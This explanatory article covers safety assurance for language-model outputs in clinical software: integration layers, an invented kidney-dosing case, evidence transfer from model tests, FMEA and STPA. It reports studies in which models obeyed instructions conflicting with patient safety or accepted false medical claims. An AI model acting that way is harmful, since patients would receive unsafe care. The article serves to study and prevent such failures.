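# Safety assurance for language model outputs in clinical software

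## How a model's output reaches a clinician

A large language model is a program that takes in text and replies with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Hospitals and clinics now use these models to summarise patient records, draft notes and letters, answer questions about a patient's history and, in some products, suggest what to do next. Much of this happens inside the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps patients' clinical data and staff document care. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, a record-based assistant went from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). At Duke University's health system in North Carolina, Scout, a tool that searches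 and summarises one patient's record at a time, performed 80,465 tasks over eleven months (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

The model's output reaches these clinicians through the integration layer, which is all the software that retrieves the patient's data, assembles the prompt (the text the model receives), checks the answer, displays it, writes it back to the record, keeps a log and takes over when no usable answer comes. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system's risk to patients is acceptably low for a stated use. Tests of the model cover only one component of that system. The integration layer can make a sound answer dangerous or block a dangerous one.

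The components exchange data through application programming interfaces, fixed sets of requests that one program uses to get data or work from another. The common standard for patient data is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which gives each allergy, test result or prescription an agreed format that different systems can read. Many of the products are clinical decision support, software that gives staff information or advice about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. An old and familiar example is a warning that two drugs interact.

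### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A 74-year-old woman is in hospital with an infection. Her doctor wants to start an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, so a patient with weak kidneys needs a smaller dose. Eleven weeks ago, a blood test put her kidneys' filtration rate at 92 millilitres a minute, which is normal. This morning's test put it at 28, a severe reduction. The doctor opens an AI assistant in the patient's record and asks for the right dose.

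Retrieval returns the result from eleven weeks ago. The model receives a normal value, correctly applies the dosing rule for normal kidneys and recommends the standard dose. A pharmacist who saw only the same prompt would probably agree. If the doctor follows the advice, the drug will build up to a toxic level in the patient's blood.

### The path of the request

The table shows what happens to the doctor's question from the click onwards. The last column shows how control is usually divided among four parties: the model developer, the manufacturer (which makes the clinical software), the record vendor and the deployer (the hospital or clinic that puts the software into use). One organisation can hold several of these roles. Saint-Luc, for example, built its own integration layer, so it is both manufacturer and deployer.

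| Step | Receives | Passes on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A click, an event in the record or a scheduled time | User, patient and task | Record vendor; deployer grants access |
| Retrieval | Patient identifier, data types, time window | Selected results, medications and notes | Manufacturer; record vendor supplies the interface, deployer the local data |
| Prompt assembly | Question, selected data, standing instructions | One block of text | Manufacturer or record vendor |
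| Call to the model | Prompt and settings | Text, or an error | Model developer; manufacturer picks version and settings |
| Parsing | The model's text | Separate fields, such as drug, dose and interval | Manufacturer |
| Gate | Fields and checking rules | A released, changed, blocked or escalated output | Manufacturer; deployer may add local rules |
| Display | The released output and its sources | What the clinician reads | Manufacturer, within the record vendor's screens |
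| Write-back | Text or an order | A new entry in the record | Record vendor; deployer sets permissions |
| Logging | Data from every step | A trail for later review | Manufacturer and deployer |
| Fallback | An error, a delay or a block | A notice, or another way to do the task | Manufacturer; deployer plans the ward's procedure |

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system with much the same parts, where the trigger for a task can be a click, an event or a schedule. When a user opens the assistant at Saint-Luc, the record issues an access token, a digital pass that limits retrieval to the selected patient and to data the user may already see. In the example, this step works, and the system has identified the right doctor and patient.

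The example goes wrong at retrieval, and the fault is plausible. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the ChatEHR team first drew its data from a reporting database that updated only nightly, and moved away from it because clinicians need current data. With a source like that, this morning's blood result doesn't appear until tomorrow, so a correct query for the latest kidney test returns the one from eleven weeks ago.

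Even with a live connection, developers must choose which data to fetch. The Saint-Luc assistant always includes allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. It then adds documents from the hospital's own files, up to a limit of 20 documents or 50,000 characters. Laboratory results are not among the data it always includes, so in a system that followed the same list, a kidney test result would reach the model only if one of the added documents mentioned it. Errors in the hospital's own systems can also keep data from the model. During the pilot, one physician suspected that the assistant could access imaging reports but not pathology reports. Griot and colleagues trace an omission of this kind to pathology results that the hospital's FHIR implementation had indexed incorrectly.

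Some systems let the model choose which data to retrieve. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 retrieval tools for the database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and let it decide which to call for six infection-control tasks. The model consistently chose and ran the correct tools. However, the test covered only eight patients, and even a correct call would return an old kidney result if the database were out of date.

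Prompt assembly combines the retrieved data, the question and standing instructions within a size limit. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early summariser from the record vendor Epic that used one fixed prompt and three types of clinical note, with a limit of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) for input and output together. Text that did not fit could not influence the summary. Stanford's prompt instructs the model to use only facts in the supplied notes and not to fill gaps from general medical knowledge. This is a sensible defence against invented facts, but it makes the answer depend entirely on retrieval.

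Prompt assembly determines whether a value keeps its date. The Saint-Luc prompt includes the recording date of every standing item so that the model can detect and flag outdated information. The prompt in the example gives the number 92 without a date. A date would help, but eleven weeks is a plausible age for a kidney result, and a model might well use it anyway.

The software sends the prompt to a computer run by the model developer, a cloud company or the hospital itself. The computer usually returns text, but sometimes it returns an error. Parsing then splits the text into fields that other software can use. To make parsing reliable, Saint-Luc constrains the model's output to a predefined format. This guarantees the form of an answer but not that its content is correct. The standard dose, in the right field with the right unit, will parse even if it is wrong for the patient.

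The output then passes through a gate, which releases, blocks, changes or escalates it before anyone sees it or it takes effect. Some gates are ordinary code with fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. In *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026) favour keeping such checks separate from the component that writes the text. In end-to-end tests of one radiotherapy system with that design, the model's summaries matched the code's results every time.

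A gate can apply a good rule at the wrong time. Scout is meant never to answer without evidence from the record, but Yeh and colleagues describe a narrow gap that could have let it do so. A retrieval component could start returning evidence and then fail, leaving none when the model wrote its final answer. The check for evidence ran only once, after the component's turn, so it could have missed this failure. Duke's developers fixed this without changing the model. They moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every deployment.

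The example would pass Scout's corrected check because the advice rests on a real result from the right patient's record. It would also pass a maximum-dose rule because the standard dose is below the maximum. Only a comparison with the newest result would catch the error, and that requires a more current source than retrieval used.

The clinician may see the advice alone or with the information it is based on. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and selecting it opens the source note or data point. The Saint-Luc assistant lists its sources under the answer, with links that open them inside the record. If the display in the example shows "92" and its date beside the dose, a clinician who remembers this morning's result may notice that 92 is out of date. If the clinician accepts an output, write-back may copy it into a note, letter or order, where colleagues will read it without seeing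 the prompt.

Logging takes place throughout this process. Duke records the response, citations, response time and feedback each time someone uses a saved task, so staff can find the users whom a defect may have affected. To explain the kidney case, an investigator would need the whole configuration, meaning the exact model version, settings, prompt, retrieved data and checking rules that produced the output. Without the retrieved data, the log would show a reasonable question and a dangerous answer, and the investigator would very likely blame the model.

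Fallback is what the system does when an output is missing, late, blocked or unfit for use. Someone has to set the time after which an output counts as late. Scout's median response time was 39.9 seconds, but one response in ten took longer than 153 seconds, and one piece of feedback from the Saint-Luc pilot reads "No response after 3 minutes". In the kidney example, no fallback starts because every step has finished without returning an error.

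### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to patient harm, and harm is the injury itself. In the example, the hazard is a wrong dose that the screen presents as correct, and the harm is poisoning by the accumulated drug. The overnight copy of the data is the source of a failure mode, which is a particular way a component or step goes wrong. Here the failure mode is the return of an outdated result. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, similarly distinguishes technical risks from clinical hazards. The technical risks include output errors, unavailability, integration failures and data loss. The clinical hazards include missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed outputs.

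Severity is how bad the harm would be. Shah and colleagues grade the worst harm that an unedited summary could cause as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Likelihood is how often the harm is expected to occur, and risk combines the two. A control is any measure that lowers the severity or the likelihood, and residual risk is the risk that remains with all controls in place.

Some invented figures show how likelihood builds up along the path. Suppose the assistant answers 50,000 dosing questions a year and retrieval returns an outdated kidney result for 1 in 500. In 1 in 10 of those cases the patient's kidneys have since weakened enough to change the dose, and the doctor fails to notice half of the wrong doses that result. The chance that a question ends in a wrong dose is then

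1/500 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/10,000,

or about five patients a year. Now add a control that refuses kidney results more than two days old and works nine times in ten. The expected number falls to one patient every two years. For that patient the injury is as severe as before, since this control acts only on likelihood. It also creates extra work elsewhere: many patients have no result from the last two days, and each of them now needs a fallback.

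Accuracy differs from safety. It measures how often outputs agree with a reference, and a test that used the example's prompt would mark the standard dose as correct. A test can also mark a seemingly harmless output as wrong. In the Saint-Luc pilot, physicians reported a single hallucination (a statement with no basis in the source) among the summaries, which was that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The attending physician said that this was true and that nobody had written it down yet. A comparison with the record counts the statement as an error, but it is hard to see how it endangered the patient.

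Security means protection against intrusion, leaks and deliberate misuse. In the first months of 2026, Duke's security office examined whether patient data could leave the institution or cross between patients, and whether users could provoke overtly harmful content. It approved Scout on 3 April. That month, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked so plausible that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the errors. The security review did not cover such errors because Duke assessed clinical correctness separately. Before any affected output entered a patient's chart, Scout's general prompt was changed to instruct the model to copy medication details word for word and not calculate doses.

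### Informing, drafting and acting

How much a wrong output matters depends partly on how it is used. Some outputs give a clinician a summary or advice to read before doing the work. Others pre-fill a draft, such as a note, a reply to a patient or an order awaiting signature. Others trigger an action, such as sending a referral or placing an order, without a further decision by a person.

One product can do more than one of these. NHS England's list of functions for ambient scribes includes transcripts, summaries, referral letters, entries in the health record and suggested tasks. Its guidance tells deployers to ensure that users review and approve outputs before any further action. Users can also change what a product does. NHS England warns that free-text instructions can take a product beyond its intended purpose even when the user does not intend it. The physicians at Saint-Luc had mostly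 asked for better access to information, yet a quarter of the pilot's conversations involved requests for possible diagnoses.

In the kidney example, an informing assistant displays the standard dose, but the doctor still has to write the prescription and may check this morning's blood test first. A drafting assistant fills in the order, so the wrong dose goes ahead unless the doctor changes it. If the assistant can place the order itself, the dose goes to the pharmacy, and any further check depends on the pharmacist or the bedside nurse.

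## When evidence about a model holds for the clinical system

Suppose the manufacturer of the kidney assistant had tested its model before release. Pharmacists wrote 3,000 dosing questions, each with a current kidney result in the prompt, and found no harmful output. The manufacturer then tells the hospital that the assistant is safe because the model tested safe. The assistant can still give the doctor the wrong dose even if the model did test safe.

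Moving from a tested model to a working system is a case of evidence transfer, which means using safety evidence gathered in one setting to support a claim about another. Here the transfer needs five premises:

1. The test inputs resemble what the integration layer sends.
2. The configuration tested is the one in use.
3. The output arrives complete, in time and attached to the right patient.
4. The reader uses the output as the test assumed.
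5. All of this stays true.

The premise about inputs does not hold in the kidney example, because none of the pharmacists' 3,000 questions contained an eleven-week-old result in place of the newest one.

### Inputs and configurations

Patient records are usually messier than test questions. *Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* describes an attempt to match recalled drugs to patients' medication lists without a language model. Some prescriptions were missing from the lists. The lists also showed the drug the doctor prescribed, which could come from a different manufacturer than the one the pharmacy dispensed. The record's drug codes leave out the manufacturer, so a recall of one company's lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, matched every lisinopril prescription of the same strength. A language model given such a list would lack the same information.

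A model's error rate also depends on the form of the input. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study from early 2026 in which researchers tested whether models would repeat false medical claims. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted the false claims in roughly 32% of cases overall, but in almost 47% when the claim appeared in a realistic hospital discharge summary. A manufacturer that tested a model on the full mix of inputs and then used it to read discharge summaries would have underestimated the rate of accepted false claims by about a third.

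Research on clinical summaries has rarely checked for this kind of difference. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Half used the same public collection of US hospital records, and 17 dealt with radiology reports. Only two tested a model on a dataset that was not used to develop it.

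As for the configuration, different models can run under the same name. Several companies may offer a model, each at its own endpoint (the network address to which other software sends prompts). A provider may compress the model to cut costs, or train it further, possibly without telling its users. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from commercial endpoints and from reference copies of four Llama models, then tested whether the two sets of answers came from the same distribution. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers differed from those of the model that Meta had released.

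More recent results are better, but they still include mismatches. In *Forty Questions* (2026), 92 of 96 endpoints gave answers that matched the advertised model. The developer's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 instead matched a later release, and an endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the earlier Kimi K2. Another 18 endpoints matched the right model but differed detectably from other providers' versions of it, although some of these differences may come from the mismatched endpoints in the comparison groups. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) likewise shows that answers alone can reveal which provider is serving a model. These comparisons show that answers differ, but not whether the differences would harm patients. A manufacturer that tests at one endpoint and deploys at another has no evidence either way about that harm.

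### What a short reminder can change

The prompt is also part of the configuration. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai measured how much a small change to it can matter, in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. They gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters are available for others to use, instructions that conflicted with patient safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of an instruction to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the request as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model had to choose one of four actions, including obeying, continuing the monitoring and asking a clinician for help.

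The study used 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 invented scenarios and 100 were adapted from real hospital records. The researchers ran each combination of case, framing and prompt ten times and collected more than 10 million outputs. Market Business News reports that 16.6% of choices were potentially harmful without a safety reminder in the prompt and 10.1% with one. The rate fell with the reminder in 19 of the 20 models.

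Adding a short reminder to the prompt removed about two in five of the harmful choices, with no change to the models. A manufacturer might test its product with such a reminder and later delete the reminder to make room for more patient data. The test result would then no longer apply, even though the model's name and version had stayed the same.

In 80.4% of the groups of ten repeated runs, the model's choice fell into the same category every time. In the rest it varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. If a model makes the harmful choice on a particular case in one run out of ten, a test that runs the case once will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

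The test cases were multiple-choice questions built around an unsafe instruction, which most hospital requests do not contain, so the percentages do not estimate rates of harm on a ward. The researchers tested no deployed system, and according to Market Business News, their paper describes the work as a proof of concept and does not estimate clinical risk. The result is good evidence that prompts matter, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often any particular product is dangerous.

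The results of a much smaller study also depend on its prompt. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters judged 90 answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. Only two answers received a low rating for accuracy or safety from any rater. However, the prompt explicitly asked for warning signs, and according to the paper, models might leave them out more often without that request.

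### From the output to the patient

A medically sound answer can be unusable if software can't read it. In a preprint, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested automatic checks on the outputs of several models. They also fine-tuned one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it further on examples of the task. Without the checks, its rate of safety violations then rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks, mostly because of formatting. The model had become worse at producing valid JSON, a structured text format that the checking software needed. Its clinical reasoning remained intact, so a physician who graded only the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong. Training the model on another 400 examples that showed the right format solved the problem.

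Clinicians were mixing up patients' records long before language models. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* recounts a case in which a patient in cardiac arrest died without intervention because someone had opened another patient's record by mistake and staff followed the "do not resuscitate" order in it. An accurate AI summary of that record would have included the same order and passed an accuracy test. Relying on the model to notice the mix-up would be unwise, since Wu and colleagues cite a study in which six language models made 1.2 million calls to health record tools and frequently failed to detect mismatched patient identities. Accuracy tests can also miss problems of timing, because they will pass a correct dose that appears only after the doctor has signed the order.

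The premise about the reader is easy to overlook because the test may not include a reader. Wu and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the first, the software withheld any output it could not verify as safe and referred the case to a clinician. At most 6% of the outputs that reached the user violated a safety rule, whichever model had produced them. In the second, no clinician was available, so outputs that the software could not repair went straight to the user. The violation rate for the weakest model, Qwen 7B, was then 44% to 50%, even with the best set of checks. A hospital that cites the 6% figure is therefore assuming that somebody answers the referrals at all hours.

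Users may also give the model tasks that the test did not cover. A test of summaries provides little evidence about how well the model handles requests for diagnoses, like those at Saint-Luc. Even for the intended task, results from Kenyan clinics suggest that the tool's effect can depend on how staff adopt it.

All four premises can hold on the day of the test and fail a month later. The developer may replace the model, or the hospital may rename a laboratory code. Repairs also change the system, as when Duke's new medication instruction for Scout created a configuration that earlier tests had not covered. According to UA.News, the Mount Sinai researchers want developers and healthcare organisations to automate safety tests and repeat them after model updates. This would detect a worse model, but it would not detect a renamed laboratory code unless the tests ran through the hospital's own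 retrieval.

### How much a failed premise can cost

A short calculation shows what these premises are worth. Let A mean that all five hold in a given use of the system. Let "harm" mean that the use puts the patient in danger, whether through a harmful output or through one that is missing, misfiled or misused. The bar in P(harm | A) stands for "given that". The total probability of harm is then

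P(harm) = P(harm | A)·P(A) + P(harm | not A)·P(not A).

The model's tests provide no estimate of P(harm | not A), because they took place with the premises in force. But no probability can exceed 1, and putting 1 in its place gives an upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A)·P(A) + P(not A).

Tests of the model supply P(harm | A). If the model's true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the pharmacists' 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

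Now suppose that A fails in 1% of uses. The bound for the system is

0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for the model. At 50,000 questions a year, this allows for up to 550 dangerous uses, and the model's own errors under test conditions account for only about 50 of them. More testing of the model barely helps:

| Clean tests of the model | Uses in which A fails | Upper bound on P(harm) |
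|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 1.10% |
| 30,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The bound is cautious because it counts every failure of A as dangerous, and most are probably not. For example, an old kidney result does no harm if the patient's kidney function has not changed. If only one failure in twenty put a patient in danger, the bound would fall from 1.1% to about 0.15%, but using the lower figure would require evidence for that fraction. Testers can help by deliberately giving the model old or incomplete data, although this covers only the failures they think of. Model testing cannot reduce P(not A), which depends on the integration layer, the hospital's data and the people who use the system.

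The 1% is an assumption, and replacing it with evidence requires checking real uses. By the rule of three, if staff audit 300 randomly chosen uses and find that all five premises held each time, the 95% upper bound on P(not A) is 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 audited uses, as many as the pharmacists' tests. The bounds from the audit and the tests each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the two together is at least 90%. Random audits also work badly for failures concentrated in time. An unannounced change of model can make A fail in every use until somebody notices. If uses are spread evenly over the year, four days of this would affect more than 1% of them, and an audit from the month before would not detect it.

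The rule of three also assumes that tests are independent. Ten runs of one case show how consistent a model is, but they add little about other cases. Close variants of a case have the same problem. If the 501 invented Mount Sinai cases behaved like only 50 independent ones, finding no harmful outputs would still allow a harmful rate of about 6%. Even independent tests can't rule out a substantial error rate if there are few of them. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, which dealt with abnormal cervical screening results, GPT-5.3 made no unsafe major errors in 36 responses, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

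### How safety engineers treat reused parts

Engineers have long built safety-critical products from parts that others made for other purposes. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, calls such parts "software of unknown provenance". The term covers existing general-purpose software, such as an operating system or a database, and software without adequate development records. A medical device manufacturer may use such software but must identify the exact version and plan how to handle updates. For software whose failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify what the device needs from it and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to a hazard.

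A hosted language model, one that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, fits the definition well because it is a general product and the clinical manufacturer has no full record of how it was developed. Specifying what the device needs from the model is also useful. The kidney assistant, for example, might need it to give the dose in the hospital's guideline for a given filtration rate.

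The fit is poorer for versions and faults. A database on the manufacturer's own server stays the same until somebody updates it, whereas a hosted model can change while keeping the same name, as the Mistral endpoint suggests. An ordinary fault list describes the conditions under which each fault will occur, but a language model may give a dangerous answer once and a sound one the next time under the same conditions. A developer could therefore publish at most a list of the kinds of error it has seen and how often they occur under stated conditions.

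Car makers use another approach, which the automotive standard ISO 26262 calls the "safety element out of context". A company that makes a microcontroller often doesn't know which car will contain it, so it writes down the safety requirements and operating conditions it expects, develops the chip to meet them and passes these assumptions on with the product. The car maker then has to compare the assumptions with the actual vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, someone must change the car or the chip, or show that the difference is harmless.

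The manufacturer of the kidney assistant left out this comparison. But the supplier's half of the arrangement is largely missing for language models. The chip maker designs its product around assumed safety requirements from the beginning. A general-purpose model has to write code and translate letters as well as answer clinical questions, and its developer has no particular hospital's dosing task in mind. The developer's test reports and terms of use may help, but they do not replace a list of assumptions about, say, the age of a kidney result. The clinical manufacturer has to write this list itself and run the tests to support it.

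Computer scientists have a more formal version of the idea, the contract of assumptions and guarantees. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour whenever the assumption holds. Two components fit together if the guarantee of one is enough to satisfy the assumption of the next. (Modular safety arguments apply similar reasoning to the safety case of a whole system.)

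In the kidney example, the model's contract could assume that the filtration rate in the prompt is the laboratory's newest, and guarantee a dose that follows the guideline. The retrieval contract can guarantee only the newest result in a database that updates overnight, which may be missing results from the same day. Comparing the two contracts would reveal this gap before the system was used for a patient.

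Engineers can sometimes prove that a guarantee about a conventional program always holds. For a language model, the guarantee is a rate with a confidence level, such as fewer than 1 harmful output in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For many clinical products, this guarantee depends on the assumption that the free-text notes the model receives in use resemble the notes in the test. That assumption is hard to state, and it is much harder for software to check than whether a result has a date and belongs to the right patient.

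### What published evaluations measure

Most published evaluations cover only a small part of this. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a systematic review, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) sorted 247 studies by what they measured. Accuracy was the most common, with 143 studies, followed by control of harmful information with 23, robustness with 17 and privacy with two. No study measured security. The review had no category for whether an output arrived in time or in the right patient's record, so it doesn't show how often researchers checked this.

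These counts are rough. The researchers searched for studies in January 2025, so the review misses nearly everything on the models now in use. They had a language model sort the studies and checked the result with an automated consistency test, not against human judgement. Some categories are also odd. "Fairness and inclusiveness" came second with 93 studies, but it includes measures of whether an answer was concise or comprehensive, so fewer studies must have examined fairness in the usual sense. Matsuoka and colleagues stress that they found gaps in reporting, which do not prove that the models perform badly.

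The main pattern is still believable, partly because Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of clinical summaries found something similar. Only one of its 30 studies analysed risks to patient safety. *Large Language Models in Surgery* also notes that peer-reviewed evidence on commercial tools inside health records remains limited and that much of the available information comes from the vendors' marketing. A hospital may therefore have little more than model benchmarks to rely on, and the Stanford team behind ChatEHR found these insufficient.

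### What model tests are good for

Wu and colleagues call the choice of model the first-order determinant of safety in their experiments. Without any checks, the five models' violation rates differed more than tenfold, and this gap was larger than any improvement that the checks alone achieved. When the software could refer cases to clinicians, the rates became similar, but the clinicians' workload would have differed greatly between models. Fewer than half of Qwen 7B's outputs reached the user, compared with over 99% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and clinicians would have had to deal with the rest.

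Other comparisons show large differences between models. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* found potentially harmful errors in 10% of the simplified reports from Mixtral-8x22B, 8.3% of those from Llama-3-70b and none from GPT-4o. PPC Land reports on a Stanford and Harvard test of 31 models on 100 real primary care consultation cases, in which the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst more than 40. When error rates are this high, the hypothetical 1% for failures of A is a minor part of the total, and finding a better model or giving it an easier task should come first.

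Tests of models can therefore show that one model makes fewer dangerous errors than another under the same conditions. They can also justify rejecting a model for a task. If it often gives wrong doses with complete and current data, a hospital has little reason to expect better results with real records, and the checks would have to catch every error. The manufacturer can use the kinds of error found to decide where to put those checks. However, rankings transfer less reliably than they might seem to, because a large gap between two bare models may be a small one in the finished product. In the cervical screening study, guideline-based instructions improved all three models and brought larger absolute gains to the weaker ones, although the difference in gains was not statistically significant.

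These tests cannot support an estimate of how often the assistant causes harm on the ward. Sending the test questions through the whole system, with the hospital's own retrieval and the final prompt, is worth doing but can still miss rare faults. In the invented figures for the kidney assistant, outdated results cause one harmful output in 5,000 questions. A test of 3,000 questions through the complete system would have a 55% chance of producing no harmful outputs from this fault. Asking about the database's update schedule would have revealed it within a minute.

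## Finding the ways the integration layer can fail

Asking about the update schedule takes a minute, but somebody has to think to ask. Failure analysis makes such questions routine. Before a system goes live, a small team works through it and writes down how it could hurt a patient. For the kidney assistant, the team would need a developer who knows where the data come from, a pharmacist, and a doctor or nurse who would use the answers.

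Analysts can look for ways the integration layer could fail by using failure mode and effects analysis to trace how a failure in each part of the system could affect the patient. They can also use system-theoretic process analysis to work back from an injury to the decisions that could cause it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

American military engineers introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s, and manufacturers and hospitals later adopted it. A team using FMEA lists the components and what each one is supposed to do. For each component, the team records how it could fail, why, what would happen to the patient, and which existing control might prevent the failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detectability, where a 10 means that almost nobody would notice the failure in time. The team adds controls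 where it thinks they are needed and scores those failures again.

Part of the analysis for the kidney assistant might look like this, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Severity × occurrence × detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Returns an old kidney result | Database updates overnight | Standard dose for failing kidneys | None | 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 |
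| Prompt assembly | Drops the date of the result | Template has no field for it | Model cannot tell that the value is old | Doctor can open the source | 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 |
| Model | Picks the wrong dose band | Misreads the guideline | Overdose or underdose | Maximum-dose rule | 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 |
| Parsing | Loses the dosing interval | Unexpected wording | Drug given too often | Order form demands an interval | 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 |
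| Display | Source link opens the top of a long document | Link has no page position | Doctor wastes time scrolling | User complaints | 3 × 9 × 6 = 162 |

FMEA is good at finding failures like the one in the parsing row. A developer who has to list everything that can go wrong in the parser will probably worry about a lost "every 24 hours", which few people thinking about the whole hospital would do.

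The team could have missed the failure in the retrieval row, because finding it depends on how they describe the component's job. If the job is to return the newest result in the database, retrieval does it perfectly and the team has no failure to record. They will identify the overnight copy as a problem only if the job is to return the newest result that the laboratory has issued.

### The risk priority number

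The product in the last column is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams often use it to decide what to fix first. In the table, the old kidney result and the badly aimed link both score 162, although the old kidney result could poison a patient without anybody noticing and the link is a common nuisance. A hospital that acted only on numbers above 200 would fix neither.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, so the product has no clear meaning. Multiplication also lets a high occurrence score make up for a low severity. A fatal failure scored 10 × 2 × 5 gets 100, while a minor one scored 4 × 6 × 5 gets 120.

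The occurrence score may be little more than a guess. A team that believes the database is live might give the old kidney result a 2. If it learned about the overnight update and raised the score to 5, the risk priority number would rise from 162 to 405.

In 2019, the American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook and replaced it with a table that gives the most weight to severity. A hospital could more simply require a control, or a written reason for not having one, for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its occurrence and detection scores.

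### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method for addressing accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the kidney assistant, the losses include poisoning by the antibiotic and death from an undertreated infection. The team lists both because a control against one can cause the other. If the assistant refuses to suggest a dose without a recent kidney test result, it will prevent some poisonings but delay some treatment.

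The team then draws a diagram showing which parts of the system control which others. A control action is a decision or instruction that one part uses to direct another. The assistant recommends a dose to the doctor, the doctor orders it, and the nurse gives it. Feedback flows the other way. The laboratory measures kidney function and reports it to the record, and the overnight copy carries it to the assistant. The software and everyone who makes a decision rely on a picture of the patient built from this feedback.

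In the third step, the team considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

| The action is | Assistant recommends a dose | Doctor orders the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No dose appears and the doctor guesses | The doctor waits for an answer while the infection gets worse |
| Wrong | Standard dose at a filtration rate of 28 | Standard dose for the same patient |
| Mistimed | The right dose appears after the doctor has signed | The doctor signs in the evening for a dose worked out that morning, and the kidneys have since weakened |
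| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The advice stays on the screen after a new result has made it wrong | A reduced dose continues after the kidneys recover, and the infection survives |

Finally, the team looks for ways each of these could happen. The assistant could recommend the standard dose at a filtration rate of 28 because its information about the patient dates from last night. The doctor could accept it because she assumes the assistant has this morning's test result. Both errors can happen without anything breaking. From this scenario the team can derive a requirement for a gate to enforce: the assistant may recommend a dose only after confirming with the laboratory's own system that no newer kidney result exists.

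The entries about duration have no counterpart in the FMEA table. A course of antibiotics lasts for days and kidney function can change from one day to the next, but the assistant answers each question only once. No component is responsible for reconsidering the dose, so FMEA, which lists the ways each component can fail, misses the problem. STPA reveals it because the team has to ask how long each action should last.

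STPA tends to miss small technical faults. In the drawing, "recommends a dose" is a single arrow, and the method doesn't require the team to examine that step closely enough to find the parser that drops the interval. STPA also produces no scores, so it gives little help with setting priorities. It can also miss hazards that the drawing leaves out. If the team draws the laboratory and the assistant's database as one box, the analysis will miss the overnight copy between them, much as the badly worded FMEA did.

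FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, whereas an STPA scenario can combine several. A doctor may notice that a result is old if its date is shown, and a missing date does little harm if the result is new, but an old result with no date is much more dangerous. A sensible plan is to begin with STPA and then use FMEA on the software behind the most dangerous arrows in the STPA control diagram.

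### Orders that reached nobody

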